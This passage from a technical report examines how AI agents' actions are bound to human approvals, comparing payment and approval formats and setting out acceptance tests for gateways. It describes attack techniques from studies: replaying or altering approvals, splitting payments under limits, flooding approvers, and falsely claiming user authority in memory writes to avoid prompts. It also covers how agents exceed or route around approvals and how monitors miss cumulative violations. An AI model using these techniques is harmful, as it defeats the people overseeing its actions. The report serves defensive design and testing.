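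A match shows that both records refer to the same approved attempt, but not that the action took place or had any effect. The approval record also has the gateway's signature instead of the approver's, so an outsider has to trust the gateway about who approved the action.

The digest differs for each attempt, so an investigator can tell a payment from its retry. This also makes the digest a poor choice for an EIP-3009 nonce meant to stop the retry from paying a second time.

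### EMVCo's framework for card payments

EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications behind chip cards and contactless payments, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and is asking for feedback. The proposal includes "Intent Services", which merchants, banks and card networks could use to register and retrieve what a consumer authorised, before, during and after a payment. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and mark payments that involve them. The framework was still in development in October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), so developers can't yet build against a finished format.

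### The formats compared

| Format | Action fingerprint | Recipient | Presenting agent | Window | Nonce | Where use is recorded | Can a third party verify the approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Hash of the merchant's checkout | Payee, and an audience in the examples | Agent's key in open mandates | Optional | In the examples | Agent's software; payment companies may also check | Yes, from the user's or provider's signature |
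| EIP-3009 | Hash of the payment fields | Payee, contract and blockchain | Anyone, or only the payee | Required | 32 bytes | Token contract | Yes, but only that the wallet's key signed |
| ADR 0030 | Digest of the whole action | Part of the action | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, but each approval works once | Toolkit | Not tested |
| EP receipts | Hash of canonical JSON | Part of the action, plus the service | Named, without a key | Required | At least 128 bits | Executing service | Yes, offline |
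| OASNT | Hashes of the action and screen text | Part of the action | Not fixed | Required; 120 seconds advised | Required | Each verifier | Yes, if it trusts the phone's registered key |
| NOA digest | Digest of the approval and action | Part of the parameters | Not fixed | In the separate grant | At least 128 bits | Outside the format | Only the gateway's signature |

### Which format to use

AP2 is the natural choice for a card purchase from a merchant that supports it. A closed mandate is safer than an open one when someone is available to approve the finished order. For a payment in digital dollars, EIP-3009 has the strongest consumption record in the table, provided the agent doesn't hold the wallet's key.

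Neither format suits the running payment if it remains an ordinary bank transfer, because S-88 would have to start signing checkouts or accepting tokens. The company would do better with its own gateway, a conditional update in its database and an idempotency key that the bank honours. If an auditor may ask for proof, the company can add an EP receipt or keep the passkey signature that Agent Step-Up collects.

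An internal administrative action, such as deleting a shared folder or giving an employee access to a database, usually stays within one company. ADR 0030 is a good starting point because the same company runs the gateway and keeps the record. The developer should include the state of the folder or account in the approved action and check it again before execution. EP receipts are worth the extra work when two managers must approve, or when the people who run the approval system shouldn't be able to forge its records. OASNT is an alternative if approvers already use company-managed phones.

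A coding tool may ask for approval dozens of times an hour, mostly for commands that affect one machine, so portable signatures add little. The tool needs to tie each approval to the exact command, its arguments and the working directory, and run only that. Some existing software already does much of this. Kodathala and colleagues found that code approval in AutoGen, a library for building agents, ran exactly the code the approver had accepted and asked again for every call. The OpenAI Agents SDK also rejected changed arguments, but restoring an earlier state of the run let an approval work twice. Developers using the SDK should therefore keep the consumption record outside the saved run. When the coding tool deploys software to a live service, the approval should go through the company's gateway like any other administrative action, with the exact commit in the descriptor.

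## Testing whether the bindings hold

Whichever format a company chooses, someone has to check that the finished gateway enforces it, and a published checklist can help them decide what to require. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, has 191 requirements at three levels. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. At that level, an earlier version of the chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires that approvals be tied to the exact parameters, the requester and the context, work only once and expire. The numbering has since changed. Requirement 9.4.3 used to cover tamper-evident logs and now covers replacing agents' credentials, so an acceptance report should quote the version as well as the requirement number.

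### Preparing the tests

The tester needs a copy of the gateway connected to a mock bank, two agents, two services that both recognise the approver's signature, and a clock she can set. She should count payments in the mock bank's record, because agents often report success after causing a duplicate.

The gateway should log approving, issuing, claiming and sending separately. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) counted events this way in tests of its gateway design for company agents. When a request had altered parameters, it reported one approval, one issued authorisation and no later events. Separate counts also help locate a fault. Two claims for one authorisation point to the consumption record, while one claim and two payments point to the retry code or the bank.

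Each log entry needs the authorisation's identifier, the action's fingerprint, the presenting agent, the accepting service, the time, and the decision with its reason. The log must also be complete. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for agent software in a content-management system, describes a flaw in which the software carried on after failing to save an approval, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. To check for this flaw, the tester can make the log storage unavailable and then approve a payment. The gateway should block the payment.

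Every test should start from a valid authorisation and change one thing. If the test authorisations have all expired, the gateway will refuse them and appear to pass every test, so the tester has to check the reason for each refusal.

### The acceptance tests

| What the tester does | Expected result | Trace of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one field after approval | Refusal: different action | The fingerprint of the payment sent differs from the approved one |
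| Changes the file or record after approval | Refusal: state has changed | The version at execution differs from the approved one |
| Presents the authorisation to another service | Refusal: wrong service | A service accepts an authorisation that names a different service |
| Has the second agent present it | Refusal: wrong agent | The presenting agent differs from the one named |
| Presents it late | Refusal: expired | The sending time is after the expiry time plus the tolerance |
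| Cancels it, then presents it | Refusal: cancelled | A claim follows the cancellation |
| Presents it twice | Second attempt refused: already used | Two claims for one authorisation |
| Presents it 32 times at once | One acceptance, 31 refusals | Several claims, often milliseconds apart |
| Restores an old backup, then presents a used authorisation | Refusal: used, or issued before the restoration | The bank has two payments, and the gateway's log has only the second |
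| Stops the gateway after the bank pays but before the confirmation arrives, then retries | The original result, or "outcome unknown" | Two bank payments for one approval |

The tester should repeat the first test for every field in the schema, and once with an extra field. She should also compare the whole request that reaches the bank with the approved descriptor, because an error may not change the decision. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) deliberately made a control layer lose an argument before its policy check in 217 test cases. The decision was unchanged in 97 of them, and only a comparison of the recorded requests revealed the fault.

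To test for late use, suppose the authorisation expires at 10:03:00 and the tolerance is five seconds. The gateway should accept it at 10:02:59 and refuse it at 10:03:05. The tester should then present another copy of the case at 10:02:50 with the mock bank switched off, and switch the bank back on at 10:04. If a payment goes out, the gateway is checking the time when it queues the payment but not when it sends it.

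*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, recommends testing cancellation by checking that the system both marks the permission as revoked and refuses the action. A cached copy of the permission may still work after its status has changed.

#### Simultaneous use

The simultaneous test should use as many gateway processes and machines as the live system will. The mock bank should respond slowly, to widen any gap between checking the record and updating it.

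In He and Yu's tests, 32 or 128 callers at a time tried to claim the same authorisation. Over 6,560 attempts on 82 authorisations, exactly one caller succeeded per authorisation. These tests all ran on one workstation, so they don't cover a network failure between machines. In 28,200 two-way races between cancelling an authorisation and using it, Xu and colleagues found no case in which a cancelled authorisation went through.

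#### Restored state and interrupted payments

Restoration needs two tests, one that restores the agent's saved state and one that restores the gateway's database. He and Yu prove single use on the assumption that nobody restores an earlier record, and they didn't test a restoration, so a company that adopts their design would have to. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) includes such a test, in which a rollback did not restore the used allowance.

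A single interruption isn't enough either. He and Yu identify five moments at which a crash could leave a payment unfinished:

1. after the gateway claims the authorisation, but before it obtains the bank credential
2. after it obtains the credential, but before it records permission to send
3. after it records that permission, but before it contacts the bank
4. after it contacts the bank, but before it has a valid result
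5. after it receives the result, but before it saves it.

The expected results of these crashes come from reading the code, and the crashes were not run. A tester can stop the gateway at each crash point, restart it, and check that the bank never makes more than one payment. The gateway's saved records look the same after the third, fourth and fifth crashes, so the tester needs the bank's record to tell whether the money has moved.

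### Actions that should succeed

A gateway that refuses everything would pass most of the tests above, so the tester also needs to check that it accepts valid requests. The gateway should make an ordinary payment, accept 500 in place of "500.00", and accept an authorisation in the last second of its window. If the approver has allowed two instalments, both should go through.

Retries need particular attention because a gateway that wrongly rejects one can appear to have blocked a replay. If a payment's confirmation is lost, a retry with the same key should return the first payment's result. If the gateway returns only an error, the agent may conclude that the payment failed and ask for a new approval. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, an exact retry returned the original action's identifier without deducting from the allowance again, and the system rejected a different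 request that reused the same identifier. A tester should try both kinds of request.

Refusals should give the agent enough information to recover. Xu and colleagues gave agents 100 tasks that included an attack. The agents safely completed 9 with ordinary refusals, 37 when refusals contained structured feedback, and 55 when they also used the reason for the refusal to plan again.

Kodathala and colleagues ran 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks through Agent Step-Up and the other designs that tied approvals to actions. Every design completed all 97, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. This shows that the bindings didn't block harmless tasks when programs acted as the approvers, but people might have refused some of the requests or taken too long to answer.

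### Testing the tests

A test that has always passed may pass even when the protection it covers is missing. The simplest way to check is to switch off one protection at a time in a copy of the gateway and rerun the tests. The repeated-use tests should fail when the consumption record is off, and only the late-use tests should fail when the expiry check is off.

Shaw did this systematically by adding ten types of fault to the code at four points where the control layer could intercept an agent's action. The tests detected the fault in all 2,660 applicable combinations of test case and fault. They did less well with small random changes to the policy engines, where 25% of the altered versions that could run passed every test. Some of those changes may have had no effect on behaviour, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of faults the tests missed.

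Shaw also generated 1,360 cases, which exposed a fault that the handwritten cases had missed. In five of the generated cases, one of the four interception points couldn't process an argument and never consulted the policy. It refused the call without leaving a decision record under strict settings, and didn't stop the call under permissive ones. Testers should therefore run every test through every route by which an agent can act, and treat an action without a decision record as a failure. Shaw built the system being tested, and the results may not apply to other systems.

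The program that checks the logs needs testing too. A hash chain, in which each log entry contains the previous entry's hash, reveals later editing but not a false entry made by the gateway itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* tested its log checker on 28 altered records whose hashes had been recalculated to match. The checker rejected all 28 and accepted the 64 originals.

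Finally, a skipped test must not count as a pass. He and Yu set up their tests to fail if a required component was missing, and all 58 passed with none skipped.

### The Agent Step-Up binding trials

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials with the nine versions of their gateway. Four kinds of attack came after the approver had agreed:

- changing the action's details
- using a spent approval again
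- using a standing approval for a new recipient
- changing what an approved file path pointed to.

One version of the gateway collected an *unbound* approval. The approver still signed with a passkey on her phone, but the signature covered the agent's session instead of the action. All four attacks succeeded every time against this version and never against the full design. The unbound version's signature was genuine, so the attacks succeeded only because it did not cover the action.

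A one-time code also failed to stop any attack that changed details or file paths. The other versions that tied the approval to the action stopped every attack except 20% of the attempts to reach a new recipient. The binding worked in those cases. These versions had no standing approvals, so the approver saw a fresh request and overlooked the new recipient at a rate the researchers chose.

The total of 27,108 makes the evidence for these four results look larger than it is, because it is spread across 28 scenarios, nine versions and several simulated approvers. When the approver behaved randomly, each combination had only 20 trials. The attacking agent also used a single technique in each scenario, whereas a determined attacker would try several and adapt them to the gateway.

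### What the formal proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program broadly similar to the one Lowe used to break the Needham–Schroeder protocol. Tamarin can check a statement for any number of sessions and against an attacker who controls every message the agent sends. They checked 53 such statements, or *lemmas*, about Agent Step-Up and several weakened versions. All the results were as expected, but some lemmas were expected to be false, so the 53 results are not all proofs of safety.

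| Version in the model | Runs only what the approver approved | Signature covers the action | Works only once | Outsider can verify the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbound approval | No | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Card written by the agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No consumption | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shared-key MAC instead of a passkey | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

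Removing consumption affects only the single-use protection. An unbound approval can still be used only once, but it loses both forms of binding. A company therefore can't rely on one of these protections to provide another.

The full design's first result depends on three assumptions: an honest approval page, safe passkey registration and an approver who decides from the card. When the researchers removed any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The signature result needs only safe registration, and the single-use result needs none of the three. Even if an approver is deceived into authorising a harmful payment, the gateway will make it only once.

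The model leaves out nonces, expiry times and the text fields that a standing approval allows to vary. Each approval in the model has a fresh identifier that serves the same purpose as a nonce, because it distinguishes approvals and lets the gateway use each one only once. Without expiry times, an approval used a week late would satisfy every lemma, and only a test of the running system can show that the gateway refuses it.

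The proofs also apply to the model, not to the gateway's 5,600 lines of Python. Tamarin carries out each step of a model as a single, indivisible operation. If a programmer splits a step into a check and a later update, the real gateway can pay twice even though the model can't. The simultaneous test is meant to catch that mistake.

### Approval features in ten agent runtimes

The audit of ten agent runtimes, from about October 2026, applied a shorter set of tests to software that developers already use. Kodathala and colleagues wrote a test program for each of nine runtimes and replaced the language model with a scripted stand-in, so the results didn't depend on a model's choices. For the tenth, they read the released code. Two runtimes had two approval features each, which gave twelve rows of results.

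They could measure binding in eight rows:

| Result | Rows | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3 | Neither resuming the paused run nor editing its saved state could change the approved action |
| Partial | 1 | Resuming the run couldn't change the action, but editing the saved state could |
| Failed | 4 | The action could change through the runtime's ordinary programming interface |

The researchers didn't count it as a failure if an approver edited the action before agreeing. To test single use, they presented an approval a second time, presented it again after restoring an earlier state, and tried it with a different call. In five rows, the approval worked only once until they restored the run's earlier state, and then it worked again. These approvals had no nonce or expiry time of their own, so restoring the run also restored the permission. Two rows passed because the software asked for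 a new approval before every call.

An upgrade can change these results. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on three releases of one runtime, one with a publicly reported substitution flaw and two later ones outside the range published as affected. All three allowed substitution. The newest had fixed simple replay but still ran the action twice after a restoration. The company should therefore repeat the acceptance tests with every upgrade.

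### How little a clean run proves

Xu and colleagues found no failures in 282 trials for each of their replay and recovery tests. That doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
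```

For 282 trials the bound is 1.06%. For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 282 | 1.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A system that fails once in every 200 attempts would pass all 282 trials about 24% of the time. If a company's gateway loses 100 bank confirmations a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean one duplicate payment a day.

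The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will meet in use, so the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who picks an untested case. Repeating a test adds little when its outcome doesn't vary. If the gateway correctly refuses 5,000.00 USD in place of 500.00, it will almost certainly refuse it the next 3,000 times, and the tester would learn more by changing a different field. Races and crashes depend on timing, so it is worth repeating those tests thousands of times with different delays.

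## What these bindings do not protect against

A gateway can pass all its acceptance tests and still allow harm, because the tests show only that the approved action is the one that runs and that it runs once. They can't determine whether the approver should have accepted the action, what else it will trigger, or how it combines with all the agent's earlier actions.

### Code that an approved command sets off

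Suppose a coding agent asks to install a project's packages. The approver reads the exact command and agrees, and the gateway runs it once, unchanged. Package managers often run scripts that come with the project or its packages, and those scripts can write files or contact other machines. The command doesn't mention them, so they have no effect on its fingerprint.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) measured this and related failures in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tested whether a better token would prevent them. The token was a MAC over the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Wang recorded what the agent did without the token and then replayed the same calls through the token check, so any difference between the two rates comes from the token.

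| What went beyond the approval | Rate without the token | Rate with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent used it | 0.947 | 0 |
| Another session used it | 1.00 | 0 |
| A command within an approved pattern had wider effects | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A command approved word for word had wider effects | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.45 to 0.40 comes from one run out of 20, in which the agent added a second command after the approved one. In the other eight runs with wider effects, the agent issued exactly the approved command and every field matched.

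These rates don't predict how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Wang tested one product, with 19 or 20 runs per class, in environments built to make the wider effects possible. Wang simulated the earlier session with a placeholder identifier, because the product doesn't record which session a standing permission came from. In six further live runs, the check refused every attempt, but none of the agents then finished its task. Wang didn't test whether the token would let a legitimate handover through.

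The two zeros are still believable, since comparing two identifiers is a simple check. A token like this would probably fail to stop the wider effects in other products too, because comparing recorded fields can't reveal an effect that none of them describes. Most of Santos-Grueiro's advisories likewise involved effects that the approval did not describe.

A fingerprint of the project's files would catch a script changed after approval. It would not have helped in Wang's cases, where the code that caused the wider effects was already in place when permission was granted. Wang suggests working out what a command would trigger before anyone approves it, but didn't test this.

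Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records with traces of what ran, sorting the effects into six kinds, such as writing a file or using the network. In 40 records, the explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect. General knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17, and reading the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

On 17 further workflows, they predicted the effects and added them to the record, which cut the number of missed effects from 10 to 3. However, the resulting policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of those 17 cases, the run had only the kinds of effect that the command alone already implied. A stricter rule for requiring approval reduced the total to 7 of 18, but it didn't require approval in 2 of the 7 cases where the command-only record had missed something.

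For most commands a sandbox is more practical. The gateway runs the command where it can write only to the project folder and reach only listed network addresses. The scripts still run, but they can't do much damage outside the folder, even if nobody predicted what they would do.

Third-party tools need the same confinement. A payment tool could make exactly the approved payment to S-88 and also copy the invoice to the tool author's server. Qu, Xu and colleagues argue in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) that the system must hold every tool to its declared interface and documented behaviour. They cite an audit that found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 agent skills.

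### Truthful requests that the approver should have refused

If invoice 1047 is forged, paying it is a mistake even if every detail on the approval card is accurate. The approver's signature proves only that she approved the payment.

People approve actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that real participants approved 40.3% of permission prompts for overreaching actions when they decided on actions as they came up, and 66.8% when they had written their own permission policies beforehand. The second group saw only the actions that their policies referred to them, so the comparison doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless. The analysis was also exploratory, but a 40.3% approval rate is still poor for a safeguard that depends on people refusing such actions.

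Sometimes the agent's judgement has gone wrong before it asks. Qu and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that reads manipulated product reviews and picks a bad product. Nobody has given it a false instruction, and the payee and price are correct. They write the missing property as

```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)
```

where *J* is the agent's decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the material the agent has to read, and δ any added text that has no bearing on the right answer. The general-purpose defences they review offer partial protection at best.

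A company can protect itself better by checking the facts against records the agent can't edit. Accounts departments already match invoices to purchase orders and delivery notes, and a gateway can require that match before it shows the approver the card. When an agent asks to delete files, the gateway can move them to a holding area for a week instead of erasing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable, which would help approvers decide which requests to check most carefully.

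#### Purchases the user later disowns

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent with a 5,000-dollar budget for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within its authority, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Existing card dispute processes may offer some remedy, but Wagman says no rule settles who bears the loss when the agent's judgement is at fault.

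ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still asks the user to approve each purchase. Wagman expects that users will later approve only the instruction. A signed approval of specific flights would help the airline in a dispute because it would show that the user had accepted the dates, while a signed budget would show much less. Wagman wants mandates to include conditions, such as requiring the agent to ask before any non-refundable booking. He also wants the industry to decide in advance who bears losses, for instance whichever party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

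An exact authorisation is more useful when the user never agreed to buy anything. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but no record connects the charge to the task. If the retailer had required an authorisation for that purchase, the agent would have had none to present.

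The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop standards for verifying delegated authority. As Fortune notes, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects the records of different companies.

### Permitted steps that add up to something forbidden

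Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice lines into its report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name are all as expected. A fingerprint of the report would tie the approval to its exact contents, including the lines the user wanted to keep private.

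*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested what an approver needs to see in such cases. Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Two thirds of the harmful requests could be recognised as harmful only from earlier steps.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
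|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The display in the second row is closest to an exact approval card, and people using it still accepted more than 40% of harmful requests. Adding the restriction and the history helped. Arranging the same facts around their combined effect may have helped further, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with that arrangement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on a link through several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each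 display.

The volunteers came from social media and knew they were judging an agent's requests. Half of the requests were harmful. An approver who sees one bad request a month may well do worse.

A software monitor did better. It tracked which data had gone into each file and compared the combined effect of the next action with the user's restriction. With one agent, unsafe actions took effect in 43.3% of 120 hostile runs when nothing blocked them, and in 5.0% when the monitor could stop them. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor, compared with 104 without it.

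The monitor detected 86.2% of cumulative violations when it had a memory of earlier steps, but only 20.0% without one. When part of the event record was missing and the gate blocked every uncertain case, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. A gateway that detects cumulative violations must therefore monitor reads and file copies as well as the actions that need approval.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with a live agent. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent's permitted steps together exceeded the limits of the user's consent. A guard that tracked how the steps combined eliminated the failure, but one that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

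#### Large actions split into small ones

If the policy requires approval only for payments above 500.00 USD, an agent can make ten payments of 490.00 USD without a prompt. In the Agent Step-Up trials of Kodathala and colleagues, split payments always succeeded when the gateway had no aggregate limit and never succeeded when it had one. The default limit is five actions or 200 USD per ten minutes, not counting reads. Above that limit, the gateway requires a fresh approval, even if the agent has a standing approval.

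An agent could stay just under that limit all day and still move almost 28,800 USD, so a company also needs daily and monthly limits. *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, lets an authorisation set caps on each call, on the cumulative amount and on the number of uses. These caps only control spending under one authorisation, so if the agent holds several, someone still has to add up all payments from the account.

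### Floods of requests

An agent that can't alter an approval can keep asking until the approver makes a mistake. If she accepts one harmful request in five, the agent has a 49% chance of success after three requests (1 − 0.8³) and a 99% chance after twenty.

Kodathala and colleagues found no cap or rate limit on pending approvals in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could measure this. In five of them, a single model turn raised 20 approval requests. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, accepts six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals.

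Floods succeeded every time without these limits and still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. The approver was again simulated, and with 20 trials per figure, the interval around 60% runs from 39% to 78%. The rates could be quite different for a real person, but the failures would have the same cause, because each remaining request is another chance to make a mistake.

The company should therefore treat a lock-out as a sign that the agent may be compromised, and have somebody other than the tired approver review its session before it can ask again. The company also needs another way to pay urgent bills in the meantime, because otherwise a hostile agent could stop legitimate payments by getting itself locked out.

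### When a trusted part is wrong

The gateway relies on facts about its tools that somebody has written down. Xu and colleagues added errors to those facts to test how much CapLease, their system for counting uses of an approval, depended on their accuracy.

| Error in the trusted inputs | Security cases that ended in unsafe execution |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The organisation's policy left out | 1.5% |
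| Outside content recorded as having the user's authority | 94.1% |
| Tools with side effects marked as read-only | 97.1% |

Each row covers 9,584 cases. The researchers applied each error deliberately and throughout, so the percentages measure how much the system depends on an input, not how often people get it wrong. One bad entry among fifty tools would expose only that tool's actions. Signing the entry wouldn't correct it, so a second person should review each declaration. A tester can also call every tool declared read-only against a copy of the data and check whether anything changes. Until this is done, a new tool should require approval.

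Signing keys need protection from the agent as well as from outsiders. Wang's prototype didn't give the agent the signing key, but it stored the key in a file that the agent's operating-system account could read. An agent that found the file could have made its own tokens. Wang didn't test whether an agent would do this. For real deployments, Wang recommends a separate account, a secrets manager or security hardware.

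A compromised gateway is worse, because it holds the bank credentials and can pay without any authorisation. Only a check outside the gateway can stop those payments. The bank could verify the approver's signature itself, or at least enforce a daily limit that the gateway can't raise. Keeping little money in A-12 would also limit the loss. To guard against a false display, as in the Bybit theft, the approver needs a second display from an independent supplier.

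### Actions that nobody has to approve

Bindings apply only to actions that the policy refers to an approver. In one Agent Step-Up scenario, the agent wrote something to its long-term memory and claimed that a user had asked for it. This claim let it avoid an approval prompt, and the write succeeded under every design. False information in memory can influence requests the agent makes weeks later. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an agent's account of where a request came from should never decide whether approval is needed.

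The few attacks that got past the trusted card used allowed actions, including fetching a web page. A fetch can send data as well as read it, because the address can carry data to whoever runs the site. A list of permitted sites is a better control for this than asking the user to approve every page.

*Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents look for other routes when they are refused. This is often useful, since an agent may be able to finish the job without the sensitive file. It becomes a problem when the user objected to the result and the gateway blocked only one way of producing it. Claude Code refused one such switch between tools in all 19 of Wang's runs. A company should still check that its own gateway applies a restriction to every tool that can produce the same effect.

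#### Disclosure through permitted reads

An agent can reveal private information without sending any of it. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when a busy block is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. She is free on both days, so each message is permitted. But the choice of day depends on whether the block is the interview, so someone who notices the pattern can learn about the interview.

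Pandey and colleagues express the user's restriction as a rule about any two runs, *t* and *t′*:

```
if    low(t) = low(t′)  and  D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here *low* is the request and other ordinary inputs, and *hi* is the private context the agent read. *D* picks out the part of that context the user agreed to share, such as which slots are free. *obs* is what the agent sent, and α keeps the parts that matter, such as the slots it offered. If two runs differ only in the reasons behind the busy blocks, the agent must offer the same slots in both.

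A single run can never break this rule, because comparing it with itself shows no difference. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag anything. Using a more capable model doesn't remove this limit. Nine language models approved almost all the individual actions but flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems in the paper's survey compares runs.

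An agent may choose among free slots partly at random, and then comparing even many runs gives only statistical evidence of a leak. A monitor could instead block every message after the agent has read something private, but that would make the agent useless. Giving the agent a calendar that shows only free and busy times is much simpler, because its offers can't depend on reasons it has never received.

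### Does exact binding wear approvers out?

If each approval covers one action, an agent that does forty things in a morning may need forty approvals, and people read the fortieth less carefully than the first. On this view, a rough approval that someone reads is worth more than a precise one that goes unread.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure. A user who always says yes may therefore not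 want the product to stop asking.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more likely to accept with each prompt. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the gateway sent no prompts, 35% when it prompted for every action, and 31% when it prompted only about amounts and new payees. Most of the successful attacks in the last case used actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The ranking changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish that fewer prompts are safer. But it suggests that a company can drop many prompts with little added risk if it keeps the important ones.

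The usual reply to the objection is that bounded standing approvals and better displays reduce the approver's work. The evidence for standing approvals is mixed. In simulated attempts to reach a new recipient, they reduced the success rate from 20% to zero when the approver read the main fields, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading. They made no difference in the fatigue simulation, where no task repeated a similar action, so nobody has yet measured how many prompts they save.

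Rules that users write for themselves look weaker still. In an early sample of 94 people from the study of user-authored policies, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking users about actions as they arose (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 of the 94 were in the group that wrote rules.

Better displays improve decisions, but the decisions still take time. In the study of cumulative consent, each decision took 33 seconds with the best display and 16 seconds with a short description. At those rates, forty decisions would take 22 minutes instead of about 11.

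*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes other ways to interrupt people less. One is to bundle related actions into a single decision, which fits exact binding well because one fingerprint can cover a list of three payments. Approving a plan is looser, since a plan usually leaves the details open. Some coding tools run everything inside a sandbox and prompt only when an action would leave it.

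The objection is persuasive for coding tools, where the sandbox should provide most of the protection. It is much weaker for a company that pays a few invoices a day, where the number of prompts depends mainly on which actions the policy sends to the approver. A looser binding reduces prompts only by letting one approval cover several actions, and the approver then no longer knows exactly what she has agreed to.

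### Harms and further controls

| Harm | Relevant binding, if any | Further control needed |
|---|---|---|
| An approved command sets off other code | Fingerprints of the command and project files, which catch only later changes | Sandbox, and inspection of scripts before approval |
| The approver accepts a harmful action shown truthfully | None | Independent check of the facts, and reversible actions where possible |
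| The user disowns a purchase | Action and task, as evidence of what the user approved | Agreed rules on who bears the loss |
| Permitted steps complete something forbidden | None that covers the history | Monitor that tracks where data came from and can block the action |
| The agent splits a large action | Cumulative cap within one authorisation | Totals for the whole account by day and month |
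| The agent floods the approver | Stable fingerprint, which merges identical requests | Rate limits, lock-out and review by another person |
| An attacker controls the gateway, a key or the display | Approver's signature, if the bank checks it | Bank limits, protected keys and an independent display |
| Facts about a tool are wrong | None | Second reviewer, and tests of what each tool changes |
| The policy allows a harmful action without approval | None | Narrower policy, sandbox and list of permitted sites |
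| Permitted reads influence what the agent discloses | None | Withholding data the task doesn't need |
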